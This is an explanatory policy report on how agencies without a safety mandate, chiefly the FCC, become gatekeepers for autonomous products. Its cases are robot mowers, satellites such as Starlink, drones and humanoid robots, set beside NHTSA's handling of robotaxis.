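# When regulators without a safety mandate become gatekeepers for autonomous systems

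## How a regulator becomes a gatekeeper by accident

Companies that build drones, robots, self-driving cars and AI models answer to many government agencies, most of them created long before these products existed. Some manage radio spectrum or airspace. Others control exports, license taxi companies, or enforce advertising and data protection law. In several countries, such agencies have come to decide whether an autonomous system (a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step) reaches its users, although no legislature asked them to judge how the system behaves. A small American case from 2015, about a lawnmower, illustrates most of this pattern.

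### The lawnmower and the telescopes

In January 2015 iRobot, the Massachusetts maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio spectrum and communications in the United States, to waive one of its rules for a robot lawnmower. WGBH's *We Might Welcome Robot Lawn Mowers, But Astronomers Aren't So Happy* (2015) explained that keeping such a mower on the lawn usually meant digging a trench around the grass and burying a wire in it. iRobot wanted to spare its customers the digging, but satellite positioning and lasers had both caused problems. Fortune (2019) reported that Colin Angle, the chief executive, later said the company had twice abandoned the project as impossible.

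The solution was to use radio beacons. The FCC's *iRobot Corporation Request for Waiver of Section 15.250 of the Commission's Rules* (2015), the order that settled the matter, says the owner of a typical lawn would push four to nine stakes into the ground, each with a small transmitter attached. The mower would exchange signals with one stake at a time and calculate its distance from the stake by measuring how long the signals took to travel. After several such measurements, it could work out its position on the lawn.

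The stakes transmitted between 6240 and 6740 MHz. Low-power devices may use those frequencies without an individual licence, but Section 15.250(c) of the FCC's rules bans "fixed outdoor infrastructure" there, and the stakes were fixed in lawns. The FCC had adopted the ban in 2004 to stop people from linking such devices into wide-area communications networks. iRobot argued that its stakes could not form such a network because they exchanged signals with each other only during set-up, and afterwards only with the mower.

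One party, the National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO), objected. Its telescopes detect methanol in space by its faint emissions between 6650 and 6675.2 MHz, which is within the mower's frequency range. NRAO calculated that a telescope with a clear line of sight could pick up interference from a mower 89 kilometres away. It asked the FCC to make iRobot avoid those frequencies or fit the mowers with location technology that would stop them from working near an observatory. iRobot put the distance nearer 19 kilometres. It also argued, based on Google Maps, that many observatories were surrounded by deserts or forests, where people do not keep lawns, but NRAO dismissed this claim as "silly".

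The FCC granted the waiver on 12 August 2015. It found that NRAO's line-of-sight calculation greatly overestimated the reach of a transmitter less than two feet above the ground, with terrain in the way. Radio astronomy also had a weak legal position in the band, because it had no allocation of its own, only a footnote requiring "all practicable steps" to protect it. The FCC considered that requirement met by low transmitters that pointed horizontally, in a product for households. It set four conditions. iRobot could market the mower only for residential use, and had to say so on the machine and in the manual. The stakes could be no higher than 24 inches. The mower and stakes could not use the band to communicate with other devices, and the whole system had to keep to the existing limits on radio emissions.

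The FCC's order did not examine whether the mower was safe. It does not discuss the blades, children who might run onto the grass, or whether the mower would reliably turn back at the boundary. iRobot had raised safety itself, and CommLawBlog's *The Fourth Law of Robotics* (2015), from the law firm that represented the company, mentions its statistics on amputations and deaths from walk-behind machines. The FCC noted in half a sentence that iRobot "claims" its device could reduce deaths and injuries, but did not test the claim or attach a condition to it. The staff studied the navigation system with some care, but only as a source of radio noise. They knew what the beacons were for, because the FCC's own notice inviting comments, quoted in NPSTC's *Robot Mower Waiver Request Comment Sought*, described them as letting the mower "map out and stay within" its area.

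### Powers and their limits

A gatekeeper is a body whose permission a company needs, in law or in practice, to sell a product, use it or keep it on the market. The FCC was a gatekeeper for iRobot's mower, but it had no safety mandate, which is a legal duty to judge whether a system's autonomous behaviour is safe. Its duty concerned radio interference. An agency has accidental jurisdiction when its power over a product comes from an incidental feature, such as a radio or a foreign user, and not because lawmakers asked it to oversee autonomy. If iRobot's mower had used a buried wire instead of radio beacons, it could have cut the same lawn with the same blades without needing this waiver. "Accidental" describes only how the power arose, not how well the agency uses it, and nothing suggests that the FCC did its own job badly in 2015.

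The FCC probably could not have done much about the blades even if it had wanted to. A US agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, which is why the FCC ended its order by listing the sections of the Communications Act of 1934 on which it relied. A waiver must serve "the public interest", a phrase broad enough for the FCC to mention injuries, noise and pollution. But a waiver must also leave intact the policy behind the rule, and the policy behind Section 15.250(c) was about communications networks. The FCC would therefore have had little legal basis for refusing the waiver because the blades were dangerous. Blade safety is the responsibility of a different agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

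The FCC did have the power of premarket approval. Most devices that emit radio energy need an FCC equipment authorization before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States, and iRobot wanted the waiver so that its mower could get one. A regulator can instead let products on to the market and act afterwards, through recalls, fines or orders to stop. Premarket approval requires the company to make its case, so delay by the agency keeps the product off the market. If the agency acts only after products are on sale, it has to find the defect itself, and people keep using the product in the meantime.

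Premarket approval has limits too. It catches new products but tends to leave old ones alone. When the FCC stopped approving certain foreign-made equipment in July 2026, people could keep using models it had already approved, as Conventus Law explained. Approval also covers a design as it stood on the day of the application, which suits a radio transmitter better than software that the maker keeps changing. Many agencies therefore have the power to act after approval as well as before it. For example, the operator of a low-power transmitter that meets every FCC rule must still correct any harmful interference it causes, even if that means switching the transmitter off.

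### How close an agency's own work lies to safety

Some agencies with accidental jurisdiction have no duty to ensure product safety. Examples are the FCC, when it manages spectrum, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. The bureau's reach extended in June 2026 to Anthropic's AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an agency may act for national security reasons, but whether a foreign government could exploit a product is a separate question from whether the product behaves safely on its own. Any improvement in that behaviour from the agency's decisions is incidental.

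An agency with a safety duty in another area starts from a better position. The Federal Aviation Administration is responsible for the safety of aircraft and airspace. Its staff are used to asking what happens when a machine fails in flight, and that question carries over fairly well to a delivery drone, even if the law they apply was written for aircraft with pilots.

Data protection authorities protect privacy, and enforcers of advertising law protect honest dealing. Their work can affect safety indirectly. A driver who takes a misleading product name literally may stop watching the road, so a case about the name can affect the risk of crashes. But a company may be able to satisfy these agencies by changing what it tells people, without changing how the machine behaves.

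### The gap in road safety

Accidental gatekeeping matters mainly because an agency with a proper safety mandate cannot always be relied on as a backstop. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, sets federal standards for vehicles, can order recalls and has a large research programme on automated driving, but it does not approve cars before sale.

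Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and may then sell them or run them on public roads without further action by NHTSA. They may also add technology that the standards do not cover, as long as it creates no unreasonable risk and does not take the vehicle out of compliance. The standards set no performance requirements for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do the whole job of driving without an attentive human. A compliant car can therefore generally carry such a system without NHTSA's approval, as NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) explains. The agency acts later, when it collects crash reports, investigates, and enforces the manufacturer's duty to recall a vehicle whose defect poses an unreasonable risk. NHTSA described crash reporting and the investigations that follow as "principally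 reactive", because they begin only after a crash.

Standards are hard to write because the statute requires each one to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. NHTSA judged in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for automated driving did not yet exist, and it proposed a voluntary programme in the meantime. Companies would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and an independent assessor would review it. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, an NHTSA press release from the end of July, announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to speed up work on the first performance standards. Aletihad (2026) reported that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expected to have them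 by the end of the Trump administration.

Some automated vehicles do need NHTSA's permission in advance, for a reason that has little to do with how they drive. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds cars without steering wheels or pedals. Several federal standards assume a human driver and manual controls; NHTSA (2026) told Congress that those on lighting, windscreen wipers and gear shifting do. Zoox certified its cars as compliant anyway. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 and closed it in 2025 by granting an exemption. According to Just Auto, the terms required Zoox to remove or cover any claim that the cars met every standard. NHTSA limited the exemption to a demonstration programme and forbade paid rides.

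The commercial exemption followed on 31 July 2026. It releases the Zoox car from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes and glazing, and allows the company to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years (NHTSA, 2026). In return, Zoox accepted what NHTSA calls enhanced oversight, under which the agency issues operational authorizations and can widen them as the driving system matures. Morrison said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems.

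Rules about wipers and mirrors therefore gave NHTSA an advance say over driving software. It has no such say over the current fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* noted that Waymo's fleet does not need the approval Zoox needed because its vehicles lack steering wheels and pedals. NHTSA was acting within its mandate, because the legal test for the exemption concerned the vehicle's overall safety. Still, two robotaxis that drive equally well or equally badly could get very different scrutiny because only one has a steering wheel.

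Gaps like this arise because legislators and rule-writers attach duties to things they can describe at the time, such as a driver's seat, a transmitter, a fare or a foreign buyer. Few older laws describe autonomous behaviour, so either no regulator has a duty to judge it or, as at NHTSA, the regulator has the duty but nobody has finished devising the tests it needs. Meanwhile, regulators can still block autonomous systems under the rules written for the older features.

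### Questions to ask of any gate

To understand how a regulator became a gatekeeper, we need to know what triggered its power and what it then examined. These can differ. For Zoox, equipment rules triggered the agency's power, but its oversight extended to the driving. We also need to know who actually made the decision, how fast, for what reasons, and with what chance of review, as well as what changed in the product.

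The lawnmower is a fairly benign case on most of these counts. The head of the FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology made the decision under authority delegated by the commission, so people who understood radio interference ruled on it. By contrast, when the FCC (2026) exempted four Husqvarna robot mower platforms from its Covered List, a register of equipment deemed a national security risk, it considered itself required to follow a judgement made by the Department of War.

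iRobot waited a little under seven months. The FCC invited comments two weeks after the filing, and the company and the astronomers had finished their exchange by 1 April. That was a modest delay for a firm that had already spent years on the machine, though it would weigh more on one that replaces its software every few months. The order ran to five pages, answered NRAO's objection directly and left time for petitions for reconsideration. Published reasons matter more than usual when jurisdiction is accidental, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether an agency did its own job or used that job as cover for another.

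The waiver changed the product very little. The stake height came from iRobot's own design, and the company had offered to label the mower for residential use. iRobot unveiled the mower as the Terra in January 2019 and planned to sell it in Germany that year and in the United States in 2020. It suspended the launch in April 2020 and gave no new date. *iRobot Terra robot lawn mower delayed due to COVID-19* (Crowe, 2020) reports that the company gave investors two reasons, which were delays from the pandemic and the cost of the further development the mower still needed.

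## Satellites: a radio licence that became a safety review

The radio law that brought iRobot's lawnmower to the FCC also covers satellites, where the agency's review has expanded much further beyond radio interference. The FCC asks satellite operators how they will avoid collisions, how soon a dead satellite will fall out of orbit, and what they will do if too many satellites fail.

### Why a satellite needs the FCC

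A commercial satellite is of little use unless its operator can send it commands and receive its data by radio. US law requires the FCC's permission to operate a radio transmitter. In *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the order that rewrote its satellite rules, the FCC said its jurisdiction covers space objects that need a "station licence", or licence to transmit. A company that licenses its satellites in another country still needs the FCC's approval to serve American customers.

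The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses satellites that photograph the Earth, but no agency had a general power to authorise what private companies did in orbit. The FCC was therefore the one body that nearly every American operator had to satisfy before launch, and it began to use that position to ask about debris.

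Orbital debris consists of dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments of both. In low orbits it travels at more than seven kilometres a second, so a small piece can wreck a working satellite and create more fragments. In 2004 the FCC began requiring applicants to explain how they would limit debris. When it updated those rules, it said in the Federal Register (2020) that its decisions should be consistent with the public interest in keeping space usable for future satellites and the services they provide. The FCC licenses radio services in the public interest, and a collision can end a radio service. Debris is therefore less directly connected to the FCC's licensing role than interference is, but more directly connected than the blades of a lawnmower would be.

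### Swarm, Dish and the five-year rule

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to relay small amounts of data through satellites about 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick. In December 2017 the FCC refused to license the first four. It doubted that the US military's tracking network could reliably follow objects so thin, and without tracking, nobody could warn other operators that one was approaching. Swarm had fitted radar reflectors to make the satellites easier to detect, but the FCC was not persuaded. Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian rocket in January 2018. It settled with the FCC that December, paying $900,000 and accepting a compliance plan.

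The FCC could punish Swarm but could not bring the satellites back. It had no authority over the Indian launch, and its licence requirement had worked only because companies normally wait for permission. The settlement probably made launch brokers and start-ups more careful. The FCC has since turned its objection into a published rule. Under its 2026 order, satellites in low orbits must be trackable, and the FCC presumes that a satellite is trackable if its smallest dimension is at least 10 centimetres. The maker of a smaller satellite must explain how it will track the satellite.

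In September 2022 the FCC adopted a rule requiring operators whose satellites end their missions in low Earth orbit, below 2,000 kilometres, to dispose of them as soon as practicable and within five years. The earlier US guideline had allowed 25 years. The rule limits how long a dead satellite can endanger others, and the FCC can check compliance without understanding the satellite's software.

The first fine over debris concerned a much higher orbit. In 2012 Dish Network promised to raise its EchoStar-7 satellite about 300 kilometres above the crowded ring of geostationary satellites at the end of its life. In 2022 Dish found that the satellite had too little propellant left, and retired it only about 122 kilometres above the ring. In October 2023 Dish admitted liability and paid $150,000. The company pointed out that the FCC's minimum disposal height did not apply to a satellite launched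 in 2002. But Dish had broken the plan it gave the FCC to get its licence, and the case depended on that breach rather than on proof of danger. The payment was small for a company of Dish's size, and EchoStar-7 remained in the lower disposal orbit.

### The dispute over authority

Shortly before the FCC voted on the five-year rule, the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Science Committee asked it to wait. They argued that Congress had given the FCC no clear authority over debris, and that a rule made without it would create confusion. Critics also doubted that a communications agency had the expertise, since NASA had done much of the technical work behind the government's debris standards. The FCC unanimously adopted the rule, replying that the Communications Act required it to license satellites in the public interest and that it had reviewed debris plans on that basis since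 2004.

Satellite companies had narrower complaints. Boeing, EchoStar, Planet and others petitioned the FCC to reconsider its disclosure rules on manoeuvrability and the reliability of disposal in large constellations. SpaceX filed its own petition. The FCC answered the petitions in 2024 without changing any rule. It still listed some of the harder matters raised in 2020 as proposals, including limits on a system's total probability of collision and a requirement that satellites above a certain altitude be able to manoeuvre.

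The FCC borrows much of the expertise it lacks. Applicants run NASA's Debris Assessment Software, which estimates how long a dead satellite will stay in orbit and how likely it is to hit something, and the FCC relies on the results. It also consults NASA about risks to crewed stations and science missions. This works well enough for orbital lifetimes, which follow from altitude, mass and drag. But NASA's software does not assess whether a company's collision-avoidance program makes good decisions.

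The objection about authority is stronger, because Congress never decided that a radio regulator should supervise traffic in orbit. In its July 2026 order, the FCC said it was working on a framework for accepting another agency's review of matters such as debris, and that it would incorporate certifications from the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce where it could. But the certificate that office had proposed was voluntary, while the FCC's licence is compulsory, and the FCC kept its power to review compliance and enforce its rules. The FCC also extended its reach by requiring a full FCC licence for any operator that wants the United States to register its satellite with the United Nations, even if the operator already holds a foreign licence.

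### Satellites that steer themselves

Debris policy for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, also involves autonomy, because Starlink had more than 10,000 satellites by June 2026, too many for people to steer one by one.

To help avoid collisions, operators upload their satellites' predicted paths, with estimates of the uncertainty, to Space-Track.org, a US military website. A military squadron compares these paths with its catalogue of tracked objects and sends a warning when two may come close. Software aboard a Starlink satellite then fires the thrusters if the probability of a collision exceeds a threshold. SpaceX (2026) gave that threshold as 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000.

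The public knows how often this happens because SpaceX reports it to the FCC every six months. SpaceX calls the reports voluntary because it offered to make them, but the FCC wrote the offer into SpaceX's licences. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026), the January licence for second-generation Starlink satellites, requires SpaceX to report close approaches, the resulting manoeuvres, failed satellites, and any time the avoidance system did not reduce the risk as intended.

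| Half-year | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 |

The first two figures come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), the third from de Selding's *SpaceX*, in the newsletter Space Intel Report, and the last from SpaceX. The total quadrupled in 18 months partly because the fleet and the number of other satellites grew, so the rise does not mean that orbit became four times as dangerous. SpaceX also lowered its threshold for maneuvering during the half-year to May 2025, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, so its satellites began to avoid objects that they would previously have ignored. This change probably explains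 much of the jump in that half-year.

The FCC did not set the threshold and seems not to have kept up with changes to it. In January 2026, when it considered a rival's worries about collisions, it cited a 2024 report and said that SpaceX manoeuvred at a risk of one in a million. SpaceX had lowered the threshold since that report, so the error did no harm. But the licence conditions on debris set no minimum standard for the threshold, and would not by themselves stop SpaceX from raising it again.

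### What the FCC could not see

Under its rules, the FCC treats the collision risk of a satellite that can manoeuvre effectively as zero unless there is evidence to the contrary. It counted the risk of second-generation Starlink satellites as zero because they have propulsion. The rule makes some sense as a way of sorting applications, because a satellite with thrusters is safer than one without. But in applying it, the FCC assumes that the software controlling the thrusters works, and that software is the part of the system that most needs checking.

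Viasat, a competitor of SpaceX, argued in 2022 that the FCC should consider the risk across the whole constellation, including the small risk that remains after each manoeuvre. The FCC answered that it had dealt with these points in earlier orders, and that the critics had relied on first-generation satellites and had not updated their evidence. It instead compared failures in the two generations. SpaceX reported six satellites that could not be disposed of properly in its first year of reporting on the first generation, and two in the first year of the second. The FCC admitted that the comparison was imperfect. The comparison also covers only hardware failures, since it counts satellites that lost the ability to steer but not those that steered badly.

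In 2026, Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, repeated the argument about remaining risk. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) quotes him as saying that a manoeuvre reduces the chance of a collision to about one in a million, and that Starlink could reach a million manoeuvres over its lifetime by June 2027. If each manoeuvre left exactly that risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. That is probably too pessimistic for Starlink today, because its satellites now move when the risk exceeds 3 in 10 million, and a successful manoeuvre should leave less risk than that. At 3 in 10 million, the same calculation gives about 26 per cent, which is still substantial, though neither figure is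 a forecast.

The probabilities are also uncertain. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that changes in air drag make predicted paths so inaccurate that satellites often waste fuel dodging "ghosts". Many manoeuvres could therefore reflect real danger, a cautious threshold or bad data.

The reports of failed avoidance are more useful. SpaceX listed 22 events in the half-year to May 2026 in which a satellite did not reduce risk as much as intended. It attributed 19 to poor or late predictions of the other object's path, and three to a temporary failure of Space-Track.org. Five of the 19 involved newly launched satellites that nobody had yet screened properly. Twenty-two is small beside 207,152 manoeuvres, and if SpaceX's diagnosis is right, the weak point is the data and not its own software. But the reporting conditions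 do not require an outside engineer to check that diagnosis, or require SpaceX to submit its software or results from simulated close approaches for testing.

A company's good record is also little evidence of how two automated fleets will behave together. If both satellites in a close approach move, one may cancel out the other's manoeuvre. SpaceX usually avoids this by taking responsibility for moving, or by agreeing with the other operator who will act at which stage, and the FCC accepted that practice as an answer to worries about crowding. This coordination becomes harder as Amazon and Chinese companies build large constellations. Five of the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often in the latest half-year belonged to Chinese operators. SpaceX says these operators often share neither their satellites' paths nor their contact details. The FCC cannot require a foreign operator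 to share this information if it does not serve the American market.

Even so, the FCC did several things well. It approved Starlink in stages so that it could review how earlier satellites had performed. In January 2026 it raised the second generation from 7,500 satellites to 15,000 and deferred a decision on the other 14,988 that SpaceX wanted, although it allowed an upgraded design that had not yet flown. It also set a limit that it can enforce without judging software. The FCC adds up the years that each failed satellite will remain in orbit, and if the total passes 100, SpaceX must stop launching until the FCC approves a new debris plan. The total was 0.81 in SpaceX's July 2026 report. The FCC also made reporting a condition of the licence, which is largely why the figures that Lewis and others use to criticise the system are public.

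### Faster licences, with more data

On 22 July 2026, the FCC replaced its satellite licensing rules and introduced what it called a "licensing assembly line" (FCC, 2026). Applicants certify that they meet published criteria, and the FCC presumes that an application meeting its rules is in the public interest. Staff concentrate on the exceptions. Most licences now last 20 years.

The same order tightened some safety duties. Operators must share their satellites' predicted paths, name a contact for collision avoidance, and take all possible steps to assess and reduce the risk when they receive a warning. All operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit must file safety reports twice a year, as SpaceX had urged, so outsiders should eventually be able to compare Starlink with its rivals. NASA also wanted the reports to cover high-risk events and the quality of the shared data. The FCC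 declined for now because of the burden on operators, and asked for further comment. That information was probably the most valuable the reports could have included, since SpaceX blames poor data for most of its failed avoidance events.

Sgobba instead proposed making companies state before approval how many avoidance manoeuvres a constellation will need each year, and whether its satellites have the fuel and automation to perform them. This would suit a licensing agency like the FCC, which could compare the forecast with the later reports without inspecting any code.

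### A million data centres in orbit

SpaceX's next application makes these gaps more important. On 30 January 2026 it asked the FCC to authorise up to one million satellites to serve as solar-powered data centres for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) compared this with a European Space Agency count of 16,910 satellites then in orbit. The FCC accepted the application for filing on 4 February and invited public comment, according to CIO Africa's *Elon Musk Lays Groundwork For Space-Based AI Infrastructure*. This began the review but did not approve the application. Nation Thailand's *SpaceX seeks FCC nod* (2026) reported scientists' warnings that the plan could worsen debris and disrupt astronomy.

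The satellites would fly between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, according to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*. The FCC is confident in Starlink in large part because its satellites orbit low, and SpaceX is lowering the highest of them to 485 kilometres. A Starlink satellite that failed at about 462 kilometres in June 2026 should fall back within a year. Above 1,000 kilometres, a dead satellite can stay up for centuries. If the FCC applied its 100-year limit to the data centres, a single failure at that height could halt the launches.

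## Drones and robots: the FCC's Covered List

SpaceX won its licences partly by persuading FCC staff that its satellites would avoid collisions. The maker of a new foreign-built drone or walking robot cannot persuade the FCC in the same way. Since December 2025, the agency has refused to authorise most such products because they are made abroad, relying on findings by national security officials elsewhere in the government.

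### How equipment gets on the list

Congress created the Covered List in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, when its main worry was Chinese equipment in American telephone and internet networks. The first version, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. At first, listing mainly barred network operators from spending certain federal subsidies on the equipment. Under the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, the FCC also stopped authorising new models, which closed the whole American market to those models.

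The FCC cannot start this process itself. For drones and robots, the White House convened an interagency body with national security expertise. This body wrote a National Security Determination, a finding that a class of equipment poses "an unacceptable risk" to national security or to the safety of Americans, and sent it to the FCC. The FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau then had to decide whether it was the kind of determination the Act describes. After receiving the determination on robots, the FCC (2026) concluded that it was "required" to list them, and it accepted the interagency body's definitions. From then on, no new model within those definitions could receive an equipment authorization without an exemption.

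This is much faster than ordinary rulemaking. The group sent its robot determination on 27 July 2026, and the FCC listed the robots the next day. *Tip of the Spear*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight (Goel, Inman et al., 2026), lists speed and reach among the reasons the administration prefers the FCC to other agencies. Digital circuitry gives off radio energy even in products without a radio, so the Covered List can block products that have little to do with telecommunications.

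### Drones come first

The process that led to the drone listing began in December 2024, when Congress, in Section 1709 of the annual defence act, gave national security agencies one year to decide whether equipment from two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel, posed an unacceptable risk. If they made no decision, the FCC would have to list the equipment.

The interagency group went much further. On 22 December 2025, the FCC listed the equipment covered by Section 1709 and every drone and critical drone component produced in any foreign country. The components include flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors, although the FCC later explained that it meant only parts designed mainly for drones. Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* pointed out that the group was unnamed and had issued its determination the day before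 the listing.

According to the FCC (2026), the agencies were concerned that foreign-made drones could be used for attacks, surveillance and data theft. They also objected that reliance on foreign drones undermined the American drone industry, which is an economic argument more than a security one. An aircraft counts as a drone if nobody on board can control it, whether a person steers it from the ground or it flies itself, so the definition does not depend on autonomy. The listing is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration's rules on flying drones.

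On 7 January 2026 the FCC removed two groups of drones and components from the Covered List after the Department of War found that they posed no unacceptable risk. One group was on the Blue UAS Cleared List, the department's register of approved drones. The other met the Buy American standard, a test of domestic content that the government uses in its purchasing. The second exemption matters to American manufacturers that assemble drones partly from foreign parts. On 15 June the FCC also removed toy drones.

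The January exemptions were due to expire on 1 January 2027, but by late July the FCC's list gave the date as 1 January 2028. Since the drones themselves will not change when the exemptions expire, an expiry date makes more sense as a way to press companies to move production to the United States than as a judgement about the risk of a particular machine. The exemptions do not extend to the DJI and Autel equipment covered by Section 1709, which has its own wording in the list.

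### What counts as a robot

The FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" on 28 July 2026, on the same day as power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* sets out the definition from the determination. It covers mechanical mobile devices, including humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots, that meet all of these conditions:

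- The device can move on the ground, which includes walking, navigating and avoiding obstacles.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, in response to commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any ground station or docking station.
- It has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
- It has a component that can provide a wired or wireless network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction.
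- It contains software, running on the robot or remotely, that controls its autonomous navigation or movement, perception, data collection or remote command and control. Software here includes firmware and "AI or machine-learning model weights", the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

The definition excludes connected vehicles of any weight, vehicles that run only on rails, drones, and underwater vehicles that can operate without a person inside. It also excludes medical devices such as surgical robots, artificial limbs and powered wheelchairs. Finally, it excludes fixed robots intended for industrial or medical use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* reads the definition as excluding a robot arm bolted to a factory floor but probably including the same arm on a mobile base.

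A covered robot, like a covered drone, need not be autonomous. A machine that only follows commands from a distant operator meets the second condition. In August the FCC confirmed that automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses, may be covered even if they follow fixed paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Household machines can also meet the definition. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) gives robot vacuums and lawnmowers as examples. The weight limit exempts few robot vacuums, because the dock's weight counts towards it.

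The network condition reflects the source of the FCC's power over these machines. FCC rules use the same speed, 200 kilobits per second, to define an "advanced communications service", and the 2019 Act concerns equipment for such services. The group probably chose that speed to keep robots within the Act. A heavy humanoid with no network connection would not be covered, though it could injure people just as easily.

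Model weights are the part of the definition most closely tied to the robot's behaviour. Including them also prevents a company from avoiding the definition by running the robot's AI in a distant data centre. But the FCC considers the weights only to decide whether the machine is an advanced robotic device, not to assess what the model has learned to do or how often it makes mistakes.

### Two identical humanoids

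A robot is "foreign-produced" if it does not qualify as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American standard. To qualify under the federal purchasing rule, *25.101 General*, most manufactured goods must be made in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of all components. That threshold rises to 75 per cent for items delivered from 2029.

Suppose two companies in Ohio build humanoid robots with the same design, motors and software, so the robots behave the same way. Each robot contains $20,000 worth of components. The first company spends $13,400 of that on American components (67 per cent), while the second spends $12,600 (63 per cent) because it buys one $800 part from South Korea instead of Michigan. Under the 65 per cent test, the first robot can get an FCC authorization in the usual way. The second counts as foreign-produced and cannot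 get one unless the Department of War exempts it.

However, the government has waived the domestic-content part of the standard for "commercially available off-the-shelf" items, meaning products that sell in substantial quantities to the public and that the government buys without modification. If the second humanoid qualified, it would need only to be manufactured in the United States, and both robots would pass. Morgan Lewis mentions this waiver in its analysis of the robot listing, while Steptoe and Crowell & Moring describe the content test without mentioning it.

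A new model would probably struggle to qualify for the waiver. The waiver applies to government purchases, and an application to the FCC is not a purchase. It also requires sales in substantial quantities, which a robot that still needs authorization cannot have had in the United States. A company that had already sold its American-built robot widely abroad would have a better argument, but a start-up launching its first humanoid would be unwise to rely on the waiver.

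The robot's behaviour also matters little in two other cases. The same humanoid built in Germany would count as foreign-produced even if every component came from the United States. But if the FCC had authorised the German model before 28 July 2026, the company could continue to import and sell it.

The standard also does not depend on who trained the robot's AI. It is based on the cost of components, and some Chinese models are free to download. An American-built humanoid with enough American parts could therefore qualify as domestic while running a Chinese model, even though remote control and data collection are among the dangers that led to the listing.

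### Who decides

The FCC refuses the authorization, but others make most of the decisions behind the refusal. In its fact sheet on robots, the FCC (2026) said it "cannot update this list on its own" and must implement the findings of national security agencies. Steptoe's *The FCC's Covered List* likewise calls the agency's role "non-discretionary" once it receives a determination. For ground robots, only the Department of War can grant a Conditional Approval, which exempts a particular product or class of products. For drones, routers and inverters, the Department of Homeland Security can grant one too.

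An applicant for a Conditional Approval must disclose its owners, directors and any foreign government influence. It must list the robot's components and their countries of origin, say where its software comes from, and explain why it does not already build the robot in the United States. It must also submit a plan, with a timeline, to build or expand production in the United States, name a person responsible for the plan, and report progress every quarter. According to Steptoe, the department weighs national security risks, supply chain resilience and the applicant's commitment to manufacturing in the United States.

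Some of this information is relevant to security, since a buyer has good reason to care who can send software updates to a robot in a hospital or power station. But the application does not require a safety case, crash or injury data, or results from tests of how the robot behaves around people. The department could ask for more, though its published criteria give it no particular reason to ask about falls or collisions.

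An unsuccessful applicant also has little recourse. Morgan Lewis notes that the guidance sets no timetable for a decision, and that the decision is final unless the department itself changes it. A company could spend months preparing an application without knowing when it can launch its product.

The FCC still makes some decisions itself. It decides what counts as a drone component and explains how the definition of a robot applies to warehouse vehicles. It can waive its own restrictions on changes to older models and decide whether to stop imports of those models. In July it proposed to require certification, its stricter form of equipment authorization, for all products in the listed sectors, including those made in the United States. It asked whether applicants should have to list the software and hardware components in their products. Those lists would give the FCC more information about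 a robot's components, but not about its behavior.

### Exemptions so far

The Department of War has granted Conditional Approvals in several rounds. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the April approvals covered a drone from Sees.ai until 31 December 2026 and many Netgear routers until 1 October 2027. Converge Digest's *FCC Exempts Nokia Wi-Fi 8 Router, Elevon UAS* reported approvals for three Elevon drones, also until the end of 2026, and for a Nokia router until October 2027. The FCC's *Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft Systems and Routers* announced another batch. Among ground robots, the department has cleared the four Husqvarna mower platforms.

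These approvals show that foreign production is not an absolute bar, but the short terms for the drones are a problem for buyers. A company that uses drones to inspect power lines may keep a fleet for years, and it will want to know whether the manufacturer can still release a new model after December.

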